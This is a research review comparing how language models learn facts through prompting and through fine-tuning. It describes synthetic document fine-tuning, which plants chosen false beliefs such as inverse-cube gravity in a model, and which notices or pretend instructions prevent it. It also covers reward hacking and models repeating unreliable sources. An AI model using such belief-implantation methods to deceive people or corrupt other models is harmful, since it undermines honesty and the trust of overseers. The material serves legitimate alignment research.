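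The prompted model did better overall, but its advantage was smaller than on the celebrities. The nonsense words seem to be part of the reason, since accuracy in context fell substantially when Lampinen and colleagues gave the fictional celebrities nonsense names. They suspect that models make poor use of long prompts full of nonsense words. If so, the experiments with such words understate what prompting can do with ordinary text.

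The reversal curse was not absolute on the dataset with the hierarchy. Fine-tuning produced some correct reversals there, though prompting produced more. One plausible reason is that connected text mentions the same things in different positions, so the model has to predict a term in one sentence that opens another. That would fit Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding about prediction targets. Real training data is more like connected text than a list of isolated sentences, so the complete failure on the invented celebrities is probably close to a worst case. The reversal curse still occurs with real facts that text usually states in one direction. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the child only 33% of the time.

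Held-out categories were hard for both fine-tuning and in-context learning. The training set contains only one fact about each of these categories, for example that an eagle is a bird, and the test asks for everything that follows from it. The model has to find what the rest of the dataset says about birds and apply it to eagles. Having all the documents in the prompt helped only slightly, which suggests that a model can have every premise in its prompt and still not find the ones it needs.

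The results also depended on model size. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller version of the model, did worse with prompting than with fine-tuning on some of the tests, including the syllogisms. Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini models, but other researchers have found in several other model families that the reversal curse occurs after fine-tuning and not when the facts are given in the prompt.

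### Writing the inferences into the training data

If a prompted model can draw a conclusion that a fine-tuned one can't, a developer can have the prompted model write the conclusion down, then fine-tune a model on it. Lampinen and colleagues generated these conclusions in two ways. In the first, they gave a model one sentence at a time with a few worked examples, and it produced rephrasings and reversals. In the second, they gave it the entire training set followed by one document from that set, and asked it to write out everything that document implied. They then fine-tuned Gemini on the original documents and the added inferences together.

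This closed much of the gap. Accuracy on the celebrity reversals rose to about the level of prompting, and on many of the other tests the augmented fine-tuning did better than prompting. The smaller Gemini benefited as well. The added text contains no new information, since the original documents already implied all of it, but it turns the implications into tokens that the model has to predict. After augmentation, some training sentence has the name coming after the description, and the gradient can act on it. (The method is a relative of context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one.)

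An earlier remedy did something similar by rule. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping chosen pieces such as names intact. That works well for reversals, but reversing the words of two premises doesn't produce the conclusion of a syllogism. A prompted model can write both reversals and conclusions, but it can also write a false reversal, because not every sentence has a valid one. "Alice's husband is Bob" gives "Bob's wife is Alice", but swapping the names gives "Bob's husband is Alice". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) emphasizes this distinction for tests of the curse, and it applies equally to training data.

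Lampinen and colleagues got consistently better results when they split the augmented documents into single sentences and trained on each separately. Their explanation is that a model learns less from a sentence when the text before it makes it predictable. Suppose a document has just stated that trillips are taller than zax, and the next sentence begins "Zax are". The model might give "shorter" a probability of 0.95. The gradient push toward that word is one minus its probability, or 0.05. If the second sentence stands alone, the model might give "shorter" a probability of 0.5, which makes the push ten times as strong.

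*New News* (2025) found the same effect with invented but plausible news items and named it contextual shadowing. The model learned a news item less well when the training text put the item before questions and answers about it. Fine-tuning on the plain news also left the model well behind a model with the news in its prompt. The best remedy was to have the model write questions and answers about each item with the item in its prompt, and then train on those.

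So text placed before a training passage can weaken what the model learns from it, which is what a developer would want a warning to do. But shadowing depends on the earlier text making the later words more predictable. "This article is false" does very little to help the model predict the words that follow, so shadowing alone should hardly reduce how much training raises their probability.

The evidence for augmentation is weaker when the model has to learn a procedure. Lampinen and colleagues invented one that resembles taking a derivative, where "sin", for instance, becomes "meep". With only a few examples, prompting generally did better than fine-tuning. More examples improved fine-tuning and made little difference to prompting. Fine-tuning on eight examples improved when a program added a line before the answer identifying the type of formula. Lines written by a language model or placed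 after the answer didn't produce the same gain. The lines that helped may have worked mainly by getting the model to reason at test time, since the fine-tuned model wrote such a line itself before answering.

Another option is to keep the documents and add the relevant ones to the prompt when a question comes up. *Latent learning* (2025) compares this to episodic memory, the memory of particular experiences. The title refers to experiments in which rats exploring a maze learned information that was useless at the time but might be useful later. Training documents can also contain such information, but ordinary training may leave the model unable to use it for any question that differs from the original task. With the document back in its context, the model can use the information in a new way.

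### Results that favour fine-tuning

Studies of task learning, as opposed to fact learning, often find something different. Several had reported that in-context learning handles unfamiliar test data better than fine-tuning does. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) objected that these studies had compared models of very different sizes. One compared a prompted GPT-3 with a fine-tuned model about 500 times smaller, so an advantage for prompting could have come from using GPT-3 rather than from the prompting itself.

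Mosbach and colleagues compared fine-tuning and prompting on the same seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion weights, with 16 examples for each method. In the main task, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. A model that says yes whenever the sentences share their words does badly on the unfamiliar test data. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer". When the examples came from a dataset called RTE, fine-tuning beat prompting on this test by 12 percentage points at 6.7 billion weights and by 11 points at 13 billion. At 30 billion, prompting was 2 points ahead, effectively a tie.

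The paper's conclusion is more favourable to fine-tuning at the largest size, but it depends partly on a generous way of choosing which version of the model to test. A fine-tuning run produces many versions, and for some results Mosbach and colleagues kept the one that did best on the unfamiliar data itself. The margins above come from versions chosen on familiar data, which is fairer if the developer can't see the test in advance. The objection still applies to the earlier comparisons, but not to the work of Lampinen and colleagues, who used one model for both routes.

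Fine-tuning shows its clearest advantage in the study of formal languages by Ghosh and colleagues. They wrote artificial grammars whose rules generate strings of tokens, such as digits, and gave 18 open models example strings without any instructions. They then tested how well the models separated new correct strings from strings with a single error, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. After fine-tuning on around 512 strings, every model scored above 0.99. With at most 32 strings in the prompt, the average ranged from 0.59 for the Llama-3 family to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Most models also scored higher with fine-tuning when both methods used the same number of examples, and only a few, such as Mistral-7B, did nearly as well with prompting.

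The lead disappeared when Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five rules of the grammar after the model had learned it. Prompting and fine-tuning then did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the language closest to the original. Prompting was also more sensitive to the choice of tokens and did worst with those the model had barely seen in pretraining, much as it did worse with nonsense names in the Gemini experiments. The models had at most 13 billion weights, so the two methods might not perform equally well in much larger ones.

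These results are compatible with the reversal curse. Testing a model on new strings from the same grammar measures almost the same thing as the training loss, the probability of the next token in strings of that kind, whereas a reversed question tests something the loss never measured.

### Rules, examples and what the model keeps

Neither route is inherently better at learning general rules. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested this with a puzzle in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*. A red square and a blue square are both labelled "dax", a blue circle is labelled "fep", and the learner has to label a red circle. A learner that has found the simplest rule, that shape determines the label, answers "fep". A learner that compares the new item with the old ones has evidence for both labels, because a red circle shares its colour with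 one "dax" and its shape with the "fep".

Small transformers trained from scratch on an abstract version of this puzzle followed the rule when the examples were in their weights. When the examples were in the context, they split evenly between the two labels. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the later work on facts. But a language model with 70 billion weights partly followed the rule in context, while one with a billion weights hardly did. Chan and colleagues also got a small transformer to follow the rule in context by pretraining it on puzzles that required doing so. How a model generalises from its prompt therefore depends on its size and on what it learned in pretraining. Chan and colleagues did not test language models with such examples in their weights, so their study doesn't show which route is better for language models.

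Prompting and fine-tuning can also reach the same accuracy in different ways. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave Llama-3-8B pairs of numbers labelled "Baz" or "Rud" according to which side of a line they fell on. Given the same examples in the same order, the two methods were about equally accurate on new pairs. But the prompted model tended to rely on heuristics from pretraining, such as comparing the sizes of the two numbers. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, it continued the alternation regardless of the numbers, so it gave every query the same label, even a pair that the prompt had labelled differently.

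The fine-tuned model's activations had collapsed into two clusters, one per label, and lost much of the detail about the numbers. The prompted model kept that detail through all its layers. This could help explain why fine-tuned models often do poorly on new uses of the same data, since a model can't use information it has discarded. The evidence is only a correlation so far. Training with LoRA reduced the collapse.

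How well fine-tuning generalises also depends on how the model already organises its knowledge. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) built new relations on top of known ones by replacing the known answers with arbitrary animals, so that Paris maps to "crab". A model can extend such a relation beyond its training examples if it uses the original one. Across eleven models and 70 relations, the best predictor of this generalisation was how easily a linear readout could recover the original relation from the model's activations before fine-tuning. The model's ability to recall the facts predicted it less well. Mehri and Schütze call facts that support further learning "active" and the rest "inert".

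### Conditions for each route

Fine-tuning matches or beats prompting when there are plenty of examples and the later questions resemble them. Prompting is better when a question requires the model to reverse a fact or combine it with another, if the model is large enough, the text fits in its context and the words are familiar. Fine-tuning can match or beat prompting on many of these questions too if the training data spells out the inferences, but someone has to anticipate the questions. Most of the controlled comparisons used open models of up to 30 billion weights or Gemini 1.5 Flash, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Larger models were better at in-context learning in several of these studies, so prompting's advantage on inference may have grown since.

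To use a warning, the model also has to combine what an article claims with the separate statement that the article is false. Large models tend to be better at combining facts given in a prompt than facts learned through fine-tuning.

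## False documents that carry a warning

The cake article with a warning at the top is close to a real experiment. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on tens of thousands of documents that presented a false claim as true. Each document began with a notice that it was false. They then asked the model about the claim without the notice. When the claim was plausible, the notice made little or no difference, and the model came to believe the claim. An instruction to pretend that the claim was true was far more effective at preventing the belief.

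### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Synthetic document fine-tuning, or SDF, gives a model a chosen belief by training it on many machine-written documents, all written as if the belief were true. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Slocum and colleagues built on. It starts with a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact is true. For the cake fact, the context describes professional bakers who preheat their ovens to 450 °F, use frozen butter and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla. A language model lists types of document that might mention the fact, such as textbooks and news articles, then plans, writes and revises documents of each type.

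Wang and colleagues had safety uses in mind. A developer might replace a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject with errors, or plant a false belief that leads a misaligned model to reveal its misalignment.

Slocum and colleagues mostly worked with Llama 3.3 70B and implanted one fact at a time. The 40,000 synthetic documents that they mixed with ordinary web pages came to about 20 million tokens. They chose 24 false facts in four grades of plausibility:

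| Grade | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete seals its own cracks by absorbing methane |
| Event before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The uprising against Assad in December 2024 failed |

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data ends. The cake fact is in the egregious group, where the warnings did have an effect.

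Models typically came to believe a false fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and using more documents helped with the egregious facts. The best predictor of whether a model would believe a false fact was the probability it assigned to the false answer before this training.

The researchers also began each synthetic document with a short meaningless tag, which they masked from the loss. Without the tag and the web pages, the trained model kept bringing up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations. With them, it did so much less, but it still gave the false answer when asked about the subject, even though the question carried no tag. So a frame on a training document can affect when a model mentions a fact without much affecting whether the model believes it.

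### How to test for a belief

Wang and colleagues loosely define believing a fact as behaving consistently with it in a wide range of contexts, and they leave open whether language models have beliefs in any deeper sense. Three of their tests matter most here:

- **Open-ended belief:** The model answers a question about the subject, and a second model judges whether the answer fits the false version or the true one. The score leaves out ambiguous answers.
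- **Multiple choice:** The model picks between the true answer and the false one.
- **Context comparison:** The model reads a full description of the true version and of the false one, then reasons about which is more likely to be true.

Slocum and colleagues added less direct tests. In one, the model must roughly estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens run. In others, it must write code for a smart oven or find the errors in a passage that assumes the false fact.

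A model can pass one test of belief and fail another. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about inverse cube gravity, and it then used the false law to solve a physics problem. But when shown descriptions of the true and false laws side by side, it identified the inverse cube law as wrong. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues more broadly that SDF makes it no easier to find out what a model believes. The model might be playing a role, or its answer might depend on the context of the question. "Belief" below therefore means a score on these tests.

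### Notices that a document is false

The simplest frame was a generic notice at the top of every document, which described the text as synthetic and "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer version also summarized the false story and identified which parts were untrue. To check whether the model was overlooking the notice, Slocum and colleagues also tried a more conspicuous one, "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan".

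They then trained on conversations in which an assistant repeats the false fact, with a notice at the start of either the user's message or the assistant's reply. The loss covered both sides of the conversation. The notice worked slightly better in the user's message, but the pattern was the same as with documents.

| Frame in the training data | Egregious facts | More plausible facts |
|---|---|---|
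| Any of the notices, in documents | Belief falls | Little or no effect |
| Notice, in chats | Belief falls | No effect |
| Instruction to pretend, in documents | No belief forms | Belief falls on context comparison |
| Instruction to pretend, in chats | No belief forms | No belief forms |

The notices failed even though the models understood them. When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the disclaimer and recognised the text as false. Even without a notice, the original Llama model rated the documents on most subjects as highly synthetic. After training on them, models rated documents about their own implanted fact as more realistic than the original model did, and for some plausible facts, as more realistic than genuine web pages.

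Explaining SDF to models didn't make them believe the implanted facts any less either. Slocum and colleagues trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about SDF before applying SDF to them. For another set, they put the post in the system prompt after training.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that, during training, the model may not use its ability to spot false documents, or it may spot them and absorb the content anyway. The loss is compatible with both explanations because it measures only how well the model predicts the text. When the document is in the prompt, by contrast, a question about its trustworthiness makes the warning directly relevant to the next words.

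The reason the notices reduced belief in egregious facts is less obvious. One possibility is a ceiling effect. Suppose a warning lowers the log-odds of the false answer (the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the true answer's) by 1.5 for every fact. For a plausible fact that training has brought to log-odds of 4, the probability of the false answer falls from 98% to 92%. For an egregious fact at 0.5, it falls from 62% to 27%. The warning would weaken learning equally in both cases, but the effect would be clear only for the egregious fact.

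Another possibility is that a warning reduces belief only when it agrees with what the model has already learned. Training on fewer documents could separate this from the ceiling explanation, because belief in a plausible fact would then stay well below the ceiling. If the warning reduced belief under those conditions, the ceiling explanation would gain support. The difference matters in practice because a developer is more likely to worry about plausible falsehoods than about implausible ones, such as the claim that honeybees can break the sound barrier.

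### The instruction to pretend

In the most effective arrangement, Slocum and colleagues trained the model on chats with a system prompt that gave the false description, labelled it false and told the model to act as if it were true. When tested without this prompt, the model answered as though it had never learned the false facts, whether they were plausible or egregious.

The chat format alone can't explain this. Chats without any frame implanted false facts about as well as documents did, as long as the loss covered the user's messages as well as the assistant's. The GPT-4.1 models, which the researchers could train only on chats, came to believe the facts strongly. The same kind of instruction was also less effective at the top of a document than in a chat. It prevented belief in the egregious facts and substantially lowered the scores on context comparison, but did not fully prevent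 belief in the more plausible facts.

Slocum and colleagues explain the result by role-play. A chat model can speak in its ordinary truthful character or take on another one. If the instruction makes it play a pretending character during training, the weight changes may mostly affect that character and leave the ordinary one unchanged. A document gives the model less reason to pretend, since no assistant is speaking in it. A bare warning gives it no reason, because the warning describes the text without asking the model to act differently.

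Another explanation also fits the results. The system prompt contained the false description, so the model could predict many of the assistant's false statements by copying from it. That would weaken the gradient on those statements, the same contextual shadowing seen in training on invented news. The pretence condition might therefore have taught the model little about the facts because there was little left to learn from the replies. The longer document notice counts against this explanation, because it also included a summary of the false story and still had little effect on plausible facts. But that test used documents, and the shadowing may be stronger in chats.

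Three further experiments would help to decide between them:

1. Train on the same chats with the false description in the system prompt, but without a label or an instruction to pretend. If the belief still fails to form, shadowing is enough to explain the result.
2. Keep the description and label it false, but leave out the instruction. Any remaining difference from the full condition would then come from the request to pretend.
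3. Put the instruction back at test time without the description. A model that learned the facts as part of a role should now produce details that it withholds on the plain test, while a model that learned nothing should not.

Researchers could also examine the model's activations during training for signs of role-play. The third experiment is probably the most informative, because if the belief returns when the instruction does, that would be a safety problem that the plain test doesn't reveal.

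The pretence instruction has almost the opposite effect in a prompt from the one it has in training. When Slocum and colleagues put a false description in the system prompt and asked an ordinary model to pretend it was true, the model gave the false answers on the open-ended and multiple-choice tests. A model trained on chats that contained the instruction gave the true answers. Part of this contrast comes from the design, since the instruction was present at test time only in the prompt experiment. Even so, a developer who used the prompt result to predict the effect of training would have been wrong.

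### Prompted beliefs under challenge

A prompt can make a model act on a false fact almost as well as training can. With the most convincing system prompt the researchers found, Llama used the false facts in practical tasks and in rough estimates several steps removed from them. Prompting and training differed when someone challenged the model.

In one test, Slocum and colleagues added an instruction beginning "You were just finetuned on something false" and asked the model to answer from common sense and first principles. Belief fell only slightly in the SDF models but substantially in the prompted ones. In another test, a second model argued against the false claim over four turns. The SDF models mostly held their position, while the prompted models often gave way. In one debate about the Kansas vote, in which voters had rejected the amendment, the prompted model eventually conceded that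 its account was "problematic", while the SDF model kept explaining the amendment's supposed passage.

More reasoning didn't help the SDF models either. Qwen3-32B showed no consistent drop in belief as the researchers increased its thinking to about 1,200 tokens, and it changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

The two models have different information to draw on when they answer. The prompted model has the false description in its context, so it can weigh that text against the challenge and what it learned in pretraining. The SDF model has no such text in its context. Training changed what it treats as common knowledge about cakes, so an appeal to common sense may just bring up the false fact again. Someone trying to implant a fact would not want the prompted belief to collapse, but a developer would want that from a model that reads a false article. The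 prompted model also saw far less text, one system prompt compared with 20 million tokens for the SDF model.

Evidence from inside the models is less clear. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones on general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted facts. The probe tended to classify these facts as true in both the prompted and the SDF models, except the most egregious ones, so it did not detect the difference found in the debates.

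A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model with 20 implanted false facts and 20 implanted true ones, detected most of the false facts. But it missed the SDF versions of all five events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five before it. One feature the probe relied on responds to hypothetical scenarios, which hints that a model may store some implanted facts partly as suppositions, even without being asked to pretend.

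An implanted belief that survives debate does not necessarily shape what a model learns next. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained the same Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to score well) as compatible with good behaviour. This belief was meant to keep the model from becoming badly behaved in general when it later learned to reward-hack, but it did not. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) had more success with documents discussing the written specification of how a model should behave. Models trained on documents about different specifications learned different values from identical later training. Synthetic documents can evidently influence later learning in some cases, but it isn't yet clear why they fail to in others.

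### What the warning experiments leave out

Slocum and colleagues used different tests for the two routes, so the results aren't directly comparable. They measured the trained models' belief in the fact, but for the warned documents in a prompt, they asked whether the documents were trustworthy. Even if a model calls an article false, the article's numbers could still influence its answer about cakes. A full comparison would put warned and unwarned documents in the prompt and repeat the belief tests. It would be surprising if the warning then had as little effect on a large model as it had on the trained models, but this experiment doesn't show how large the difference between the routes is.

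The training data was also one-sided, which may have made the warning easy to ignore. Every synthetic document about cakes had a warning and supported 450 °F, so the warning didn't help the model predict when "450" would come next. Suppose a developer instead trains on equal numbers of warned documents that give 450 °F and unwarned ones that give 350 °F. A model that ignores the warning can then do no better than assign each number a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 at that token. A model that uses the warning can bring the loss close to zero. With the one-sided data, both models can bring the loss close to zero, so the gradient doesn't favour the one that uses the warning.

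Pretraining included true documents about cakes, but fine-tuning repeats them only if they happen to be among the web pages. In a related experiment, *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) implanted false capital cities in several small models and then tried two remedies. After 2,048 further training steps on text that left out the affected countries, a Qwen model's false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 prompts. Training on the matching true statements did suppress the false answers. The experiment did not involve warnings, but it suggests that a developer who wants to correct a falsehood should add the truth to the training data rather than rely on unrelated clean text.

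Few real corpora contain 40,000 documents about a single false fact. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that such concentrated training leaves traces in a model's activations that researchers can use to identify its subject. Methods that reduce these traces also affect the belief score. A warning might work better on a handful of false articles scattered through trillions of tokens, or it might work worse because the model would have fewer chances to learn what the warning means.

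### Hedges and stated probabilities

Most writers qualify a doubtful claim with a word such as "probably" or with a number, and seldom label a whole document false. There is very little evidence on whether a model believes a training document less when its claims are hedged this way. No published study appears to have tested this directly by training copies of a model on documents that differ only in the hedge, then comparing the copies' beliefs.

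Related work studies hedges in prompts and in models' own answers. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) studied how expressions of certainty and uncertainty in a prompt affect a model's answers. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) also studies prompts, using markers of low, medium and high commitment such as "maybe", "probably" and "certainly". Two other studies change the weights, but they train models to express confidence in their own answers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) teaches them to choose hedging phrases that match their confidence, and *ConfTuner* (2025) penalises a stated percentage that differs from how often the model is right. A model could learn either skill and still treat every hedged claim in its training data as true.

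The loss gives some reason to expect that it would. Suppose a share $q$ of the training documents give 450 °F, the rest give 350 °F, and nothing earlier in the text shows which is coming. If the model gives "450" a probability of $p$, its average loss at that token is

$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest when $p = q$. If 20% of the documents give 450 °F, training pushes the model towards a probability of 0.2. But if every document reads "there is a 20% chance that the right temperature is 450 °F", then "450" always follows these words, and training pushes its probability in that context towards one. The loss never uses the stated 20% as a number. To answer a plain question with suitable doubt, the model would have to carry over the meaning of the hedge along with the claim. It mostly failed to do this with explicit warnings.

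*Layer of Truth* (2025) varies the share $q$ directly, making between 10% and 100% of the training statements false, and measures whether the model prefers the true or the false version of each fact. Repeating the experiment with hedged statements would show how the effect of a written "20% chance" compares with that of a real 20% share of the documents.

The nearest positive evidence comes from *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), which studied models that recommend one of three flights to a user whose preferences they must infer over five rounds. One model was trained on the flights that users really chose, and the other on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which are sometimes wrong because they are based only on the user's choices so far. On new users, the second model agreed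 with the ideal assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the first. Some advantage is expected, since the second model was trained on that assistant's recommendations. But its uncertainty also followed the assistant's more closely, and when it made a mistake it leaned more towards the assistant's second choice.

Gradient training can teach a model to handle uncertainty when the uncertainty affects the answers the model has to predict. In a hedged document, the uncertainty appears only in the words around the claim.

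## Claims that come with a named source

Unlike a warning, a source line leaves the model to infer how reliable the text is. When the source is in the prompt, language models favour some sources over others, although repetition easily overrides this preference. In training, a label can change how much a model learns from a text. The best evidence for this comes from labels that had predicted, earlier in training, which texts were useful.

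### Conflicting sources in a prompt

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event, such as someone's nationality. The sources were invented too, so a model could not know the right answer or the reputation of a particular newspaper. It could only go by the type of source. The researchers asked each question with and without the sources and measured the change in the probability of an answer:

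$$SP = p(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - p(A \mid \text{tables alone})$$

For example, a model might give answer A a probability of 0.50 from the tables alone, and 0.62 when answer A is attributed to a government registry and its rival to a social media user. The score is then 0.12, or 12 points. The researchers showed every pair in both orders because models tend to favour answers in a particular position.

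All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". Eleven of them ranked government agencies and newspapers above named people and social media users, and government came first in the overall ranking. The models also favored newspapers with a large circulation and accounts with many followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against a claim from social media that appeared twice or had two accounts behind it:

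| How the social media claim appears | Average shift in the score |
|---|---|
| Two copies, each from a different account | 33.90 points |
| Two copies, both from the same account | 30.04 points |
| One copy, naming two accounts | 6.17 points |

Every model switched to the social media answer when it appeared twice, even when both copies came from one account. When it appeared only once but named two accounts, the models kept to the government's answer. This is backwards, since a second account adds some evidence and a second copy from the same account adds none.

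Instructing models to assess the sources and disregard repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning a small Gemma model to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, combined with a prompt about credibility, worked better. This reduced the effect of repeating an unattributed claim that conflicted with a government one from 45.9 points to 9.55, while the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

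*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) tested 27 models and found that most relied more on a document's assertions than on the user's. Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, strengthened this preference. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) likewise found that a false claim changed a model's answer far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when the user believed it. Claims that looked like the official output of a lookup tool were especially persuasive.

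### Stated reliability and track records

A prompt can also state how reliable a source is. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, first asked four models multiple-choice questions in five languages, then repeated each question with a sentence such as "A source that is correct 90% of the time chose option X", where X was wrong. They counted how often a model that had first answered correctly switched to X:

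| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Every switch made the answer worse, but that doesn't make every switch unreasonable. Suppose a question has ten options and a source that is right with probability $r$ spreads its errors evenly over the other nine. When the source picks X, the odds of X against any other option should go up by a factor of

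$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/9} = \frac{9r}{1-r}$$

This factor is 2.25 for a source that is right 20% of the time, 9 at 50% and 81 at 90%. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.80 and X a probability of 0.02 starts with odds of 40 to 1 against X. Of these three sources, only the one that is right 90% of the time should make it switch to X.

Gemma and Claude roughly followed this pattern. GPT-5.4 hardly responded to the number, which would be sensible if it was very confident of its answers, but Ravikiran and Vohra did not measure confidence. Qwen's behaviour is harder to defend, because it was as likely to follow a source that is usually wrong as one that is usually right. The smallest rates in the table may be noise, since the study did not measure how often a model would have switched to X without any source. The models also had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

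The word "expert" had a large effect as well. Across the four models, "A subject expert chose option X" caused a switch in 41.1% of cases, compared with 12.5% for "Most people who saw this question chose option X".

Models are much worse at using a real news outlet's reliability when the prompt gives only the outlet's name. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), how far models changed their answers had a correlation of only 0.03 with the outlet's reliability, compared with 0.07 with its popularity. Bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at favouring reliable outlets.

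Models can learn whom to trust from a record in the prompt. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, showed six models a log of river forecasts in a fictional village, where one villager had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and another in 10. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models gave a new forecast 15.5 to 41.1 points more credence when it came from the better forecaster. In five of the six models, this trust extended to the forecaster's explanations of other events when they cited natural causes, such as a fever that came from goat pens, but barely to explanations involving spirits.

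### A dubious source with no competitor

A model may need to reject a source even when it has nothing better. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models a question about an invented agency, crime or disaster, along with one document that answered it. The document was written in the style of fan fiction, a post on the anonymous forum 4chan or an unattributed rant. The prompt told the model to ignore untrustworthy sources and to say "I don't know" if it had no reliable ones.

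GPT-4o, o4-mini and o3 repeated the document's answer in more than 95% of cases, and Llama 3.3 70B in more than 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so least often, but still for 37% of the 4chan documents and 71% of the fan fiction.

The models did far better when a second, reliable document contradicted the first. When an encyclopedia article contradicted a 4chan post, GPT-4o failed to give the encyclopedia's answer 10.3% of the time and o3 only 1.3%. The models could therefore distinguish the sources, but they often copied an unreliable one when it was the only one provided. In one test with real news articles, Gemini wrote that a Reuters article was more trustworthy than a conflicting article, but still answered that it didn't know which was right. These models are now one or two generations old, and newer ones may do better.

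Ahdritz and Kleiman suspect that pretraining is part of the cause. Web documents usually appear in the training data without a source label, and two documents about the same subject seldom appear together, so models get little training in deciding between sources.

### Tags that acquire a record in training

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn, from training alone, which sources to learn from. They replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with meaningless aliases and used two random strings of six characters as source labels, here called the useful tag and the useless tag. The main experiment, on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, had three steps:

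1. **Give the tags a record.** The researchers fine-tuned the model on definitions, such as "[useful tag] xyz Cleopatra", and on separate questions and answers, such as "What did xyz do? Queen". Definitions with the useful tag always matched the answers. Definitions with the useless tag never did, so if one of them gave "abc" as Socrates, the answers about abc were false of Socrates.
2. **Introduce new aliases.** They fine-tuned the same model on definitions of new aliases, half with each tag. There were no questions this time.
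3. **Test the new aliases.** They asked about the new aliases without showing a definition or a tag, and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the person in the definition.

The model was more accurate on questions about aliases that had come with the useful tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. They describe the differences as "small but significant" across 20 runs, each with new random tags and aliases. The difference was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, although overall accuracy was lower on that test.

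When the researchers made each tag right half the time in the first step, the model no longer treated definitions differently based on their tags. When the tags were 95% reliable, it absorbed false definitions with the useful tag more than true ones with the useless tag.

Several other conditions affected the result:

- **Model size:** The effect first became noticeable in the Pythia model with a billion weights, and was stronger in larger ones. Larger models also know more about the people in the definitions, which the experiment depends on.
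- **Batch size:** The effect weakened as the researchers averaged the gradient over more documents before each step. It effectively disappeared when each step used almost the whole dataset, but accuracy fell across the board as well.
- **Word order:** The person's name generally had to come last in the definition. This fits the reversal curse, since the test gives the alias and asks about the person.

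One result does not fit easily with the idea that the model learned to rely on the useful tag. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues introduced a third tag in the second training step, the model named the people behind the new tag's aliases more accurately than those behind the useful tag's. They could not explain this, and it did not happen when they combined the two steps. The model may have learned to discount the useless tag more reliably than it learned to rely on the useful one.

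They also tried tags whose meaning the model already knew from pretraining. In a run without the first step, half the definitions used "is" and half used "is not". The model was better at naming the person when the definition used "is", but no better at answering questions about that person's country or other attributes. Someone who read that xyz is *not* Cleopatra would not conclude that xyz was a queen. The result resembles the weak effect of warnings on false documents, but in a much smaller model and with much simpler text.

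Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran an in-context version of their experiment, placing each definition directly before its question during both training and testing. The model learned to use definitions with the useful tag and ignore those with the useless one, including for new aliases. Reading the tag lowered the loss here because the tag showed whether the definition would help with the next answer. The second step of the main experiment had no questions, so reading the tag did not lower the loss in this way.

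### How a tag can change what a gradient step teaches

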